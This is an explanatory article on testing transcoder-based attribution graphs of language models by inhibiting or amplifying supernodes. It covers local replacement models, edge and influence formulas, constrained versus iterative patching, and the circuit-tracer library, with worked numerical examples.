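# Inhibiting and amplifying supernodes to test transcoder attribution graphs

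## Transcoders, attribution graphs and supernodes

An attribution graph maps how a language model produced one particular output, such as "Austin" after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Most of its nodes are features, learned units that are each active on few inputs and that people can often describe in a few words. A graph usually has too many features to read one at a time, so researchers group the ones that seem to do the same job into supernodes. To test the graph, they turn every feature in a supernode down or up at once and check whether the model changes as they would expect from the graph. The method comes from two papers that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described how to build and test the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and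 colleagues, 2025) applied them to a commercial model.

### From neurons to features

Language models of this kind receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use many neurons to process the information within each position. Finally, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

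A neuron-by-neuron map of a model's computation would be hard to interpret because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things. A researcher therefore learns little from seeing one active on a prompt. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept across many of them.

That case against neurons looks weaker than it did in 2025. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that neurons are about as easy to interpret as learned features when only the strongest activations are considered, but harder to interpret when weaker ones are included.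 The supernode method, however, was developed using learned features.

Those features come from transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used to trace circuits through MLP layers. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output, but through a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. This layer is often at least 32 times as wide as the input, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*. Each unit is a feature, with an encoder vector, the direction in the input that activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. Training penalizes both the distance from the true MLP output and the amount of feature activity. The better-known sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, and so breaks up what the model represents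 at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of computation. For this reason, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, call it a functional substitute for the MLP.

Transcoders come in two main designs. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, and its features read and write only at that layer. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer 10 therefore sums contributions from features in layers 1 to 10.

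The CLT makes explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the per-layer graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, so if the original model does work that way, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism.

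Anthropic's researchers trained CLTs for 18L, an 18-layer research model that has had only pretraining, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalized error in reconstructing the MLP outputs is about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%. Neither model is open to outsiders, so much of the follow-up work uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with public transcoders of both designs. Other work uses Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for its instruction-tuned version, and Arora and colleagues traced its raw neurons.

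### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, produces a replacement model that runs on features. It is a fairly poor copy of the original, because small errors at one layer distort the inputs to the next and compound. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded easy cases by including only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

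A map of a model that gives a different answer half the time is not much use as a map of the original. So for each prompt, researchers build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt. They record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the denominators by which its normalization layers rescale the residual stream.
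2. They put transcoder features in place of the MLPs.
3. At every layer and token position they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant. In the graph, this constant becomes an error node.
4. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at the recorded values.

The local replacement model now reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly, because it adds back whatever the reconstruction missed. The two models therefore match by definition, so the match is not evidence that they work alike.

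Suppose an MLP contributes 10 units in some direction and its transcoder contributes 8. The error node supplies the other 2, so the totals match. Now suppose a change upstream reduces the MLP's contribution to 4. The transcoder is a different function, so its contribution might drop only to 7. The error node is constant and still adds 2, which gives the local replacement model a total of 9 where the original model has 4. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Mechanistic faithfulness is their term for how similarly the two models respond to perturbations. Researchers inhibit and amplify features to test this similarity because the graph doesn't show it.

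Freezing and error-patching also leave predictable gaps in the graph. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph runs straight from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". The graph omits the interesting part, which is presumably that the model looked back for whatever had followed "Aunt" before. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any trace that reaches one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and they could not find out where the model's refusal came from. Reviewing replications by several laboratories in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases error nodes are too common for anyone to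 trace the important circuits.

### Edges, influence and pruning

What the freezing buys is linearity. The only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is each feature's own activation threshold, so the direct effect of one feature on another's input comes down to multiplication. The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's token embeddings, features at particular token positions, error nodes and output logits. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

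A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the amount by which the input to t rises for each unit of s. To compute w, one takes the decoder vector of s, carries it forward along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads to the place where t reads, and takes the inner product with the encoder vector of t. A CLT feature writes at several layers, so its w is a sum over all the layers it writes to before t reads. Routes that pass through another feature do not count. An edge is a direct effect and nothing else.

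Add up all the edges coming into a feature and the total is its pre-activation, the quantity that the feature compares with its threshold:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

For example, a "Texas" feature might receive 3.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 1.5 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error node (invented numbers again), which add up to a pre-activation of 4.0. By the graph's arithmetic, halving the "Dallas" activation while holding the other two fixed lowers the pre-activation to 2.5. If the threshold is 1, "Texas" stays active but is weaker.

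Direct edges undersell the early features, which mostly act on the output through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute an influence score that takes in paths of every length. They replace each edge weight by its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix N. Its square holds the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of all three-step paths, and the sum of the whole series has a closed form:

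B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

A node's influence is the average of its entries in B toward the output logits, weighted by each logit's probability. Because the first step discards the signs, the score measures how much a node matters but not whether it pushes the output up or down.

The same calculation indicates how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the CLT graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph scored 0.37.

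Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This reduces the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

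The cutoffs are admittedly arbitrary, and they greatly affect how many nodes remain. One acronym prompt kept 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at the default 80% and 27 at 70%. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which used Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders, had around 585 features left at 70%. For simple questions about capitals, it lowered the threshold to 40%, which left 40 to 80. Any relevant feature that was pruned will be missing from supernodes built from the remaining graph, and the display won't show that it is missing.

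### Near-duplicate features and supernodes

Many of the remaining features look like copies of one another. Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to "digital" in different letter cases and contexts, but for this prompt it only matters that the word starts with a D, and all three have positive edges to the same downstream nodes.

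Attribution graphs contain many similar features partly because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one general one. This happens often. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and the features seemed to get narrower as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) got larger. A related problem, feature absorption, leaves exceptions in general features, such as a feature for US cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles. Per-layer transcoders also add near-duplicates, because they need a separate feature at each layer where the model boosts the same concept, such as Copenhagen.

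It is unclear how far these splits follow real divisions in the model. When small models have to rhyme with "bent", the graphs show features for words ending in "-nt", in "-en" and in "-es". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues could not say whether the model combines these partial clues or the transcoder split up something simpler. Some newer evidence suggests that the transcoder is responsible. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders from training runs with different random seeds. At a width of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those tracked a single MLP neuron. The unmatched features are not necessarily noise, since two runs may split the same concept differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that any one feature is a natural part of the model.

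In both Anthropic papers, researchers grouped graph nodes by hand into supernodes to make the graphs easier to read. Each node is a feature at a token position, and a supernode is a set of nodes that the researcher treats as one unit because they seem to play the same role on the prompt. The three "Digital" features, for example, form one supernode. Arrows between supernodes summarize the edges between their members. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", where a "say" feature promotes a particular word or kind of word as the output. One chain runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin".

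Supernodes vary a lot in size and in how many layers they span. In the acronym graph, "say D_" (the features that promote a D in the right position) has six members and "say _A" has one. The "Texas" supernode that Hanna and colleagues drew for Gemma-2-2B has six features, all at the token "Dallas" but scattered from layer 4 to layer 20. Annotating a full graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, so several groups have automated it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by where their activity comes from and which outputs they affect. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) sorts features by how they respond to a handful of related prompts. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, its procedure put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while the public hand-made version has 21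 features in five.

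## What a supernode claims and what the graph predicts

In the graph for the acronym "DAG", an arrow runs from the supernode "Digital" to the supernode "say D_". Anyone who draws this makes three claims. The membership claim is that the three features inside "Digital" belong together on this prompt. The role claim is that the label describes what they do here: they detect the word "Digital" and so supply a D. The connection claim is that they drive the features that promote a D in the right position.

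One of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. The arrow might be right even if one of the three features belongs in another group, and a well-chosen group might have the wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to check whether the groupings make sense.

### Which features belong together

Ameisen and colleagues group features into a supernode when the features are active in similar contexts, have similar links to the token embeddings or output logits, or have similar incoming or outgoing edges, depending on which similarity matters for the mechanism under discussion. They also prefer that members generally promote each other and that members' effects on any downstream node have the same sign. Mutual promotion can't apply to every pair, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so two features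 that read at the same layer have no direct edge between them.

The same-sign preference rules out some groups that look natural. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late feature that is typically active just before the word "Austin" but strongly lowers the "Austin" logit. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure of the exact role. A researcher who grouped features only by context would put this one in "say Austin". But if the rest of the group adds 6 to the logit and this feature subtracts 4, switching them all off lowers the logit by only 2, and the group looks much less important than it is. Arora and colleagues often saw features with similar inputs and opposite effects on the output, so they designed their clustering to keep such features apart.

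Even with these criteria, Ameisen and colleagues call the process "inherently somewhat subjective". They tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by the graph's edges, but no automated method produced all the groupings they needed. Grouping is difficult partly because the right grouping depends on the question. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they combined some features that respond to "Michael", one that responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan", and some that respond to other celebrities into one supernode. They also included polysemantic features, one of which is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". This supernode is reasonable for asking whether the model gets from the name to "basketball", but it would be a poor one for asking how the model tells Jordan apart from other celebrities.

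The basis for a group also affects how informative its arrows are. If a researcher groups features because they have similar edges, tidy arrows between the groups are partly a product of the grouping. Patel and colleagues avoided this by having a language model group features from their descriptions, without using the layer, the token position or the flow of attribution between features. Any pattern in the arrows is then a separate finding, but the groups may combine features that share a meaning and have different functions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features that have the same role and the same name, so a wrong name can also put a feature in the wrong group.

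### What the label adds

Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. A supernode's label is narrower, since it only has to describe what the member features do on one prompt. In the Dallas graph, one member of the "Texas" supernode is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal side has little to do with naming the state's capital, so Lindsey and colleagues could treat the member as a Texas feature on that prompt. On a prompt about legislation, the same feature might belong in a different supernode.

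Labels are easy to get wrong, even in arithmetic, where researchers can run every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that detects the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, but at first they thought it represented sums ending in 5, judging by what followed it in ordinary text. Under either label, suppressing the feature on the prompt "36+59=" should weaken the final 5 in "95". Telling the labels apart requires another prompt, such as "37+58=", where a general feature for sums ending in 5 would be active and the 6-plus-9 feature would not. So an intervention on a single prompt can have the expected effect even when the label is wrong.

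Outside arithmetic, there is no full list of inputs to check a label against. Ameisen and colleagues think broad labels such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" probably cover several specialized roles at different depths of the model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* points out that automated labels for individual features are often not tested causally.

### The edge between two supernodes

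A connection claim can be given a number. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from a source supernode S to a target supernode T as

edge(S→T) = Σ_t [ f_t · Σ_s A′(s→t) ] / Σ_t f_t

where s runs over the features in S and t over those in T. For each target feature, the inner sum adds up the weights from the whole source group. The formula then averages those totals over the target group, giving each target feature a weight f_t.

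In the paper's notation, f_t is frac_external, which presumably means the fraction of a target feature's input that comes from outside its own supernode. On this reading, the weighting gives less weight to features driven mostly by their own group. For example, a late "Copenhagen" feature that gets nearly all its input from earlier "Copenhagen" features in the same supernode should count for little, because it reveals little about what drives the group from outside. A′ appears to be the edge weights A rescaled so that each entry is a share of the target's total input.

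On that reading, take a target group with two features. One gets 80% of its input from outside the group, including 40% from the source group. The other gets 50% from outside, including 10% from the source group. The edge is

(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.37 / 1.3 ≈ 0.28

The plain average of 0.4 and 0.1 is 0.25. The formula gives a little more because the source group has a stronger effect on the feature that depends more on outside input.

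You can't tell from the figure of 0.28 that one target feature gets four times as large a share of its input from the source group as the other does, or whether all the source group's members contribute or only one. Because the figure is a share of the input and not an amount, a strongly active target and a barely active one can have the same edge. The figure also depends on how the researcher grouped the features. Moving a feature into the target group turns some of the other members' input from outside the group into input from within it, which changes their weights in the average.

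Whether the edge has a sign depends on A′. To compute influence scores, Ameisen and colleagues discard the signs of the edges and then normalize them. If A′ comes from the same procedure, every edge between supernodes is positive, so readers can't tell from the edge alone whether the source group excites or inhibits its target. If A′ keeps its signs, positive and negative effects can cancel. A source group that supplies +0.3 to one target feature and −0.3 to another, with equal outside fractions, would get an edge of zero despite strongly affecting both. In either case, predicting the effect of an intervention requires the signed edges between individual features.

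Grouping features into supernodes can also create loops that the underlying graph doesn't have. In the per-layer Copenhagen graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other, but each edge between individual features runs forward through the layers. If a researcher puts all the Copenhagen features in one supernode and all the Denmark features in another, arrows run both ways between them, and the diagram no longer shows which concept came first.

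### What suppressing or amplifying a group should do

The prediction for a joint intervention follows from two facts about edges: each is proportional to its source's activation, and together they add up to the target's pre-activation, h. Suppose an experimenter multiplies the activation of every feature in a group G by the steering factor M. Each edge from G to the target is then M times its old value, and all the other edges stay as they were. If E is the sum of the original edges from G to the target, the new pre-activation is

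h(M) = h + (M − 1) · E

Suppose the target starts at 10 and gets 6 of that from the group. Ablating the group (M = 0) removes the 6 and leaves 4. Flipping the group to the negative of its original activation (M = −1) removes the 6 and subtracts another 6, which gives −2 and silences the target. Doubling the group (M = 2) adds 6, which gives 16.

The threshold limits how far inhibition can lower the target's activation. In transcoders of the kind Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature's activation equals its pre-activation when that exceeds the threshold, and is zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, the target's activation in this example drops to zero when M reaches −0.5. More negative steering can't lower it further, so if the experimenter records only the target's activation, M = −1 and M = −5 should look the same. The graph's arithmetic sets no such limit on amplification. The formula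 gives 64 for M = 10 (10 + 9 × 6), whether or not the original model would produce such a value.

The formula also explains why the same steering factor has a larger effect for some supernodes than for others. If a group supplies only 1 of the target's 10 units, M = −1 lowers the target to 8, and it takes M = −5 to lower it to 4. Similarly, in the acronym example, inhibiting "say _A", which contains a single feature, had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit at M = −1 but a visible one at M = −5. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to the group's size and partly to its indirect route through "say DA_".

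Published plots usually give the total activation of each supernode as a percentage of its original value, so the prediction for a group must sum over its members. For example, suppose a target group has two features, each at 10, and the source supplies 6 to one and nothing to the other. Ablating the source leaves them at 4 and 10, and the plot shows 70%. It would also show 70% if both features fell to 7.

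This assumes that the other sources keep their activations and that everything the local replacement model holds fixed stays fixed. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention in their experiments on the original model too, so their tests don't show how a change in features would redirect attention. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to decompose attention, which is fixed in the original graphs.

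### Following the effect along a chain

Most of the interesting claims involve more than one step, such as the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin". To keep the arithmetic simple, let each of these groups contain one feature with a threshold of 1. "Texas" has an activation of 10, of which 6 comes from "Dallas". "Say Austin" has an activation of 9: 5 from "Texas", 1 directly from "Dallas" and 3 from elsewhere. (These numbers are invented, but the direct edge is not. Lindsey and colleagues found positive connections straight from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.)

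If an experimenter ablates "Dallas", "Texas" falls from 10 to 4. It now has 40% of its original activation, so it passes on 40% of its original contribution to "say Austin", or 2 instead of 5. The direct contribution from "Dallas" disappears as well. "Say Austin" is left with 2 from "Texas" and 3 from elsewhere, a total of 5. The same steps give the other rows:

| Steering factor on "Dallas" | "Texas" activation | "Say Austin" activation |
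|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 10 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 |

While every feature stays active, each unit of change in M changes "say Austin" by 4, with 3 coming through "Texas" and 1 coming directly. At M = −1, the table has 2 rather than the 1 this rule would give, because "Texas" cannot fall below zero. Once "Texas" reaches zero, only the direct edge can lower "say Austin" further. With several features in each group, the experimenter would have to repeat this calculation for each feature, since some would reach zero before others.

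Suppose the experimenter ablates "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its original 10. "Say Austin" should then fall only from 9 to 8, because the main route is blocked. If it fell to 5, "Dallas" would be reaching it by some route that doesn't depend on "Texas", and the diagram would have the mechanism wrong even though it got the end result right. The patching method also affects what an ordinary experiment can reveal about such chains. Constrained patching, the usual method, allows knock-on effects only after the intervention layer.

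### Direction, selectivity, order and size

The simplest prediction is the direction of an effect. Inhibiting a group should lower the features it excites and raise the ones it inhibits. In the Michael Jordan graph, the basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit, so inhibiting them should push "basketball" down and "football" up. Along a chain the signs multiply, so two inhibitory steps in a row have an excitatory effect. If two routes to the same target have opposite signs, the direction of the total effect depends on which route is stronger, and arrows without numbers don't show that.

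A selectivity prediction is about which supernodes an intervention should leave unchanged. For the Dallas prompt, inhibiting "Dallas" should reduce "Texas" and "say Austin" but not "say a capital", while inhibiting "capital" should reduce "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues saw both patterns. They had chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not change them to fit the results. Where the graph has no arrow, it is safer to expect a small change than none, because pruning removes weak edges, and many weak edges can add up.

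Selectivity is especially clear in addition. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues found that inhibiting the features for a final 6 suppressed the last-digit pathway and left the magnitude pathway mostly intact. The graph predicted which pathway would fail, but not which wrong digit the model would output. With the final-6 features inhibited, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Inhibiting the features for a final 9 gave 91, where the same logic (6 plus 6) would give 92.

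The arrows suggest that inhibiting "Dallas" will make "Austin" less likely, and the labels suggest what kind of word will replace it. The "say a capital" features are still active, so the model should name some other capital. It did, and when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "say a capital" instead, it gave completions that were not capitals. The effect of a logit change on an answer's probability also depends on the other logits. If the "Austin" logit falls by 2 and every other logit stays the same, the odds of "Austin" fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If all the other logits fall by 2 as well, its probability doesn't change.

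The graph normally leaves out features that were inactive on the original prompt, so it makes no predictions about them. This matters when active features suppress others. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for well-known entities suppress "can't answer" features, so inhibiting the entity features may activate features that aren't in the graph. Researchers can add inactive features by hand, but only if they already have an idea of which ones to look for.

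Predictions about order concern where along the chain an effect should appear. The "Analytics" features in the acronym graph mostly reach the "DAG" logit through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of inhibiting "Analytics" to level off before the intervention layer reached 13. After that it should shrink, because constrained patching would hold more and more of the intermediate steps fixed. This prediction is more specific than the claim that "Analytics" matters for the answer, since it would fail if the features acted mainly through their direct edges to the output.

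The size of an effect is the most detailed prediction, and researchers rarely test it for supernodes. The formula gives a number for each target, so an experimenter could predict that "Texas" will fall to 40% and count 75% as a failure. Ameisen and colleagues call their own validation "very coarse": they typically perturb a whole supernode and check the direction of the effects. They did compare graph influence with the effects of ablating single features, but influence scores have no sign, and the comparison mainly tested whether the two rankings agreed. They suspect that frozen normalization is one reason the local replacement model gets the sizes of effects wrong even when it gets their directions roughly right. They also typically try several intervention layers and report the one with the largest effect, so the percentages in their plots are closer to best cases than to tests of a size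 predicted beforehand.

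## How a whole group of features is inhibited or amplified

The features belong to the transcoder, so an experimenter can't turn them down directly in the original model. Each MLP in that model produces an output vector at every token position. To inhibit a group of features such as "Texas" or "Digital", the experimenter has to use the transcoder to estimate how much of each MLP output comes from that group, then change the output by a matching amount.

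### Two runs of the model

The standard method of Ameisen and colleagues is constrained patching. It takes two runs on the same prompt:

1. In the first run, the experimenter changes nothing and records the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the activation of each feature.
2. The experimenter chooses a steering factor M and multiplies the recorded activation of every feature in the group by it.
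3. The experimenter chooses a range of layers and calculates what each MLP output in that range would be with the new activations.
4. In the second run, the experimenter clamps the MLP outputs in the range to these precalculated values, so the MLPs there can't respond to anything. The attention patterns stay as they were in the first run.
5. After the last layer of the range, which is the intervention layer, the model's own MLPs take over and respond to whatever reaches them.
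6. The experimenter reads out the activations of the other supernodes and the probabilities of the next tokens.

The calculation in step 3 can be written as a formula. For a layer ℓ in the range and a token position p, the clamped output is

ỹ(ℓ, p) = y(ℓ, p) + (M − 1) · Σ_s a_s · d_s(ℓ)

where y is the recorded MLP output, s runs over the group's features at position p, a_s is the recorded activation of s, and d_s(ℓ) is the decoder vector with which s writes to layer ℓ. A feature that reads at a later layer than ℓ writes nothing there, so it drops out of the sum. The factor is M − 1 and not M because the recorded output already includes each feature's contribution once.

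Suppose an MLP output measures 10 in some direction, and two "Texas" features supply 3 and 1 of that. Ablating the group (multiplier M = 0) lowers the output to 6. Setting M = −1 lowers it to 2, and M = 2 raises it to 14. The other 6 units don't change. They include whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so a poor reconstruction of the rest of the MLP doesn't distort the edit, though an error in the group's own decoder vectors does.

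The formula also gives the size of each setting's change from the model's normal state. Setting M = −1 makes a change twice as large as ablation, and M = −5 makes one six times as large. Doubling a group (M = 2) makes a change of the same size as ablation but in the opposite direction, and M = 3 is the opposite of M = −1 in the same way.

To measure the effect, the experimenter applies the transcoder's encoders to the residual stream of the second run. This step doesn't affect the model. The experimenter then divides each supernode's total activation by its original total and reports the result as a percentage, which can exceed 100%.

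The other readout is the output, as a logit or as a list of likely tokens with their probabilities. Probabilities are fairly insensitive to an intervention when the model starts out confident. If the model gives a token 99.2%, and an intervention lowers that token's logit by 1 while leaving the others alone, the probability only falls to 97.9%. The same fall in the logit would take a token from 50% to 27%.

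### Double counting

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to several layers, so editing a single layer would change only part of its edge to a later feature. The features in a supernode may also start writing at different layers. The experimenter therefore needs to edit several layers at once.

Inhibiting a group of features by subtracting each one's decoder vector at every layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice, so Ameisen and colleagues avoid it. For example, the CLT may use a single feature to reconstruct the MLP outputs at both layers 2 and 3. But in the original model, the layer 3 output may be a consequence of the layer 2 output, in which case subtracting at layer 2 already changes layer 3.

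Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 4 units to layer 2 and 6 units to layer 3, and the original model's MLP at layer 3 produces those 6 units by multiplying the 4 from layer 2 by 1.5. To ablate the feature, an experimenter subtracts 4 at layer 2, which leaves zero, so the MLP at layer 3 also produces zero. The experimenter then subtracts the feature's 6 units at layer 3 too, which leaves −6. The model now behaves at layer 3 as if the feature were active with the opposite sign instead of off. Errors like this could become large over many layers.

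Constrained patching avoids the problem because it starts from the recorded outputs. Layer 2 gets 4 − 4 = 0 and layer 3 gets 6 − 6 = 0. The output of the layer 3 MLP can't change before the subtraction, because the experimenter has clamped it.

Editing a whole group of features can cause double counting even with per-layer transcoders. When the group's members promote each other, as in the chain of Copenhagen features, subtracting the first member's contribution already weakens the second, so subtracting the second's full original contribution removes too much.

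### What clamping costs

The experimenter can't clamp every layer, because if all the MLP outputs were fixed in advance, the experiment would no longer test how the model's MLPs respond. The layer where the clamped range ends determines which effects can appear.

Suppose the group is in layer 1 and the intervention layer is 5. A feature in layer 3 reads the edited residual stream, so its measured activation may well fall. But the experimenter has already fixed the MLP outputs at layers 3, 4 and 5, and they don't reflect that fall. A supernode inside the range can therefore show a large drop on the plot that has no consequences in the model. Knock-on effects can arise only from layer 6 onward. (Direct effects are almost guaranteed by the method, so the knock-on effects are the informative part.)

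If the intervention layer is early, the experimenter edits only some of the group's writes and relies on the remaining layers to carry the change forward. A later layer lets the edit cover more of the writes but leaves fewer layers that can respond to it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this tradeoff makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to the intervention. The experimenter changes the group's activations, decodes them, and recomputes the next layer's features from the altered residual stream. Their new values change the input to the following layer, and so on to the end of the range. Features that were inactive on the original prompt can become active in this process. The experimenter then puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model, which runs the remaining layers.

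Errors compound from step to step in this experiment, although it sounds like the more complete one. Each step encodes the residual stream into features and decodes them, and the transcoder does both imperfectly. The next encoder then receives the error along with the real change. If each step passed on 90% of the change it should, only 59% would be left after five steps. In practice, the errors can also point in the wrong direction and activate features that would have stayed inactive in the original model.

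One reason to prefer constrained patching as a test of a graph is that iterative patching makes the features inside the range respond as the transcoder predicts, and the test is meant to check the transcoder's account of the model. If inhibiting "Dallas" lowers "Texas", and this in turn lowers a third group, all within the range, the experimenter has learned mainly that the replacement model is internally consistent. Ameisen and colleagues give a more practical reason. They want to check particular edges, and limiting the indirect effects makes the perturbation more precise.

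### Choices the method leaves open

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering factors as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They use negative factors because ablation often isn't enough to change the model's answer. They suspect that this is because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism. They write both "an inhibition factor of 1" and "−1×" for M = −1, while Hanna and colleagues use "ablated" for groups that they multiplied by −2 or −4. Readers therefore have to find the actual number before comparing two experiments.

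Multiplying a feature's activation can't switch the feature on if it was inactive on the prompt, because any multiple of zero is zero. The experimenter must instead set the activation directly. Ameisen and colleagues often choose a value well above the feature's typical level.

There is no standard range of layers to edit. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated many features one at a time, they edited the layer where each feature reads and the next two, a choice they called arbitrary. Hanna and colleagues edited layers 16 to 21 when they inhibited the "Texas" group in Gemma-2-2B, so that every feature they changed would have an effect. The features in that group start at layers 4 to 20, so a range ending at layer 19 would have missed the latest one. Because the range started at layer 16, the edit did not change what the earlier features wrote to layers 4 to 15.

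A supernode is a set of features at particular token positions, so the natural choice is to edit each feature only where it appears in the graph. An experimenter who wants the model to write more than one token may need to edit the features at other positions too. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which it normally continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". They multiplied the Spanish features by −2 at every position except the beginning-of-sequence token, and kept doing so as the model wrote. The model then continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This shows that the features affect the language of the output, but the graph itself covers only the first new token.

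Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns during these interventions, as they do in the graph. Recomputing them would be closer to the model's real behavior, but the result would then include effects for which the graph has no edges. The acronym prompt may contain such an effect. "National" has very little influence on the answer in the graph, and they suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention. If they are right, inhibiting "National" would make it look unimportant with attention frozen, but perhaps not with attention recomputed.

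Ameisen and colleagues don't mention freezing the normalization denominators in the original model during these experiments, so the model presumably recomputes them. If so, the edited model can rescale its residual stream in a way that the graph can't.

### The circuit-tracer library

Hanna and colleagues' library, *circuit-tracer*, can build an attribution graph, display it and run interventions. Its first release supported only per-layer transcoders, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that it later added cross-layer transcoders. Its package page lists transcoders for models as large as the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

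The user intervenes on a supernode by intervening on each of its features, since the library has no separate operation for supernodes. Four numbers specify each intervention: the layer, the token position, the feature's index and its new activation. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 at position 3 to an activation of 5. To inhibit a group of six features, the user records their activations, multiplies each by M and passes the six entries together. The web address of an annotated graph lists the features in each supernode, so the user doesn't have to copy them by hand. The library returns the new logits and feature activations, from which the user can calculate each group's total activation as a fraction of its original total.

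The user supplies activation values rather than scaling factors, so the same command can turn on a feature that was inactive. It can also edit features on a prompt that has no attribution graph.

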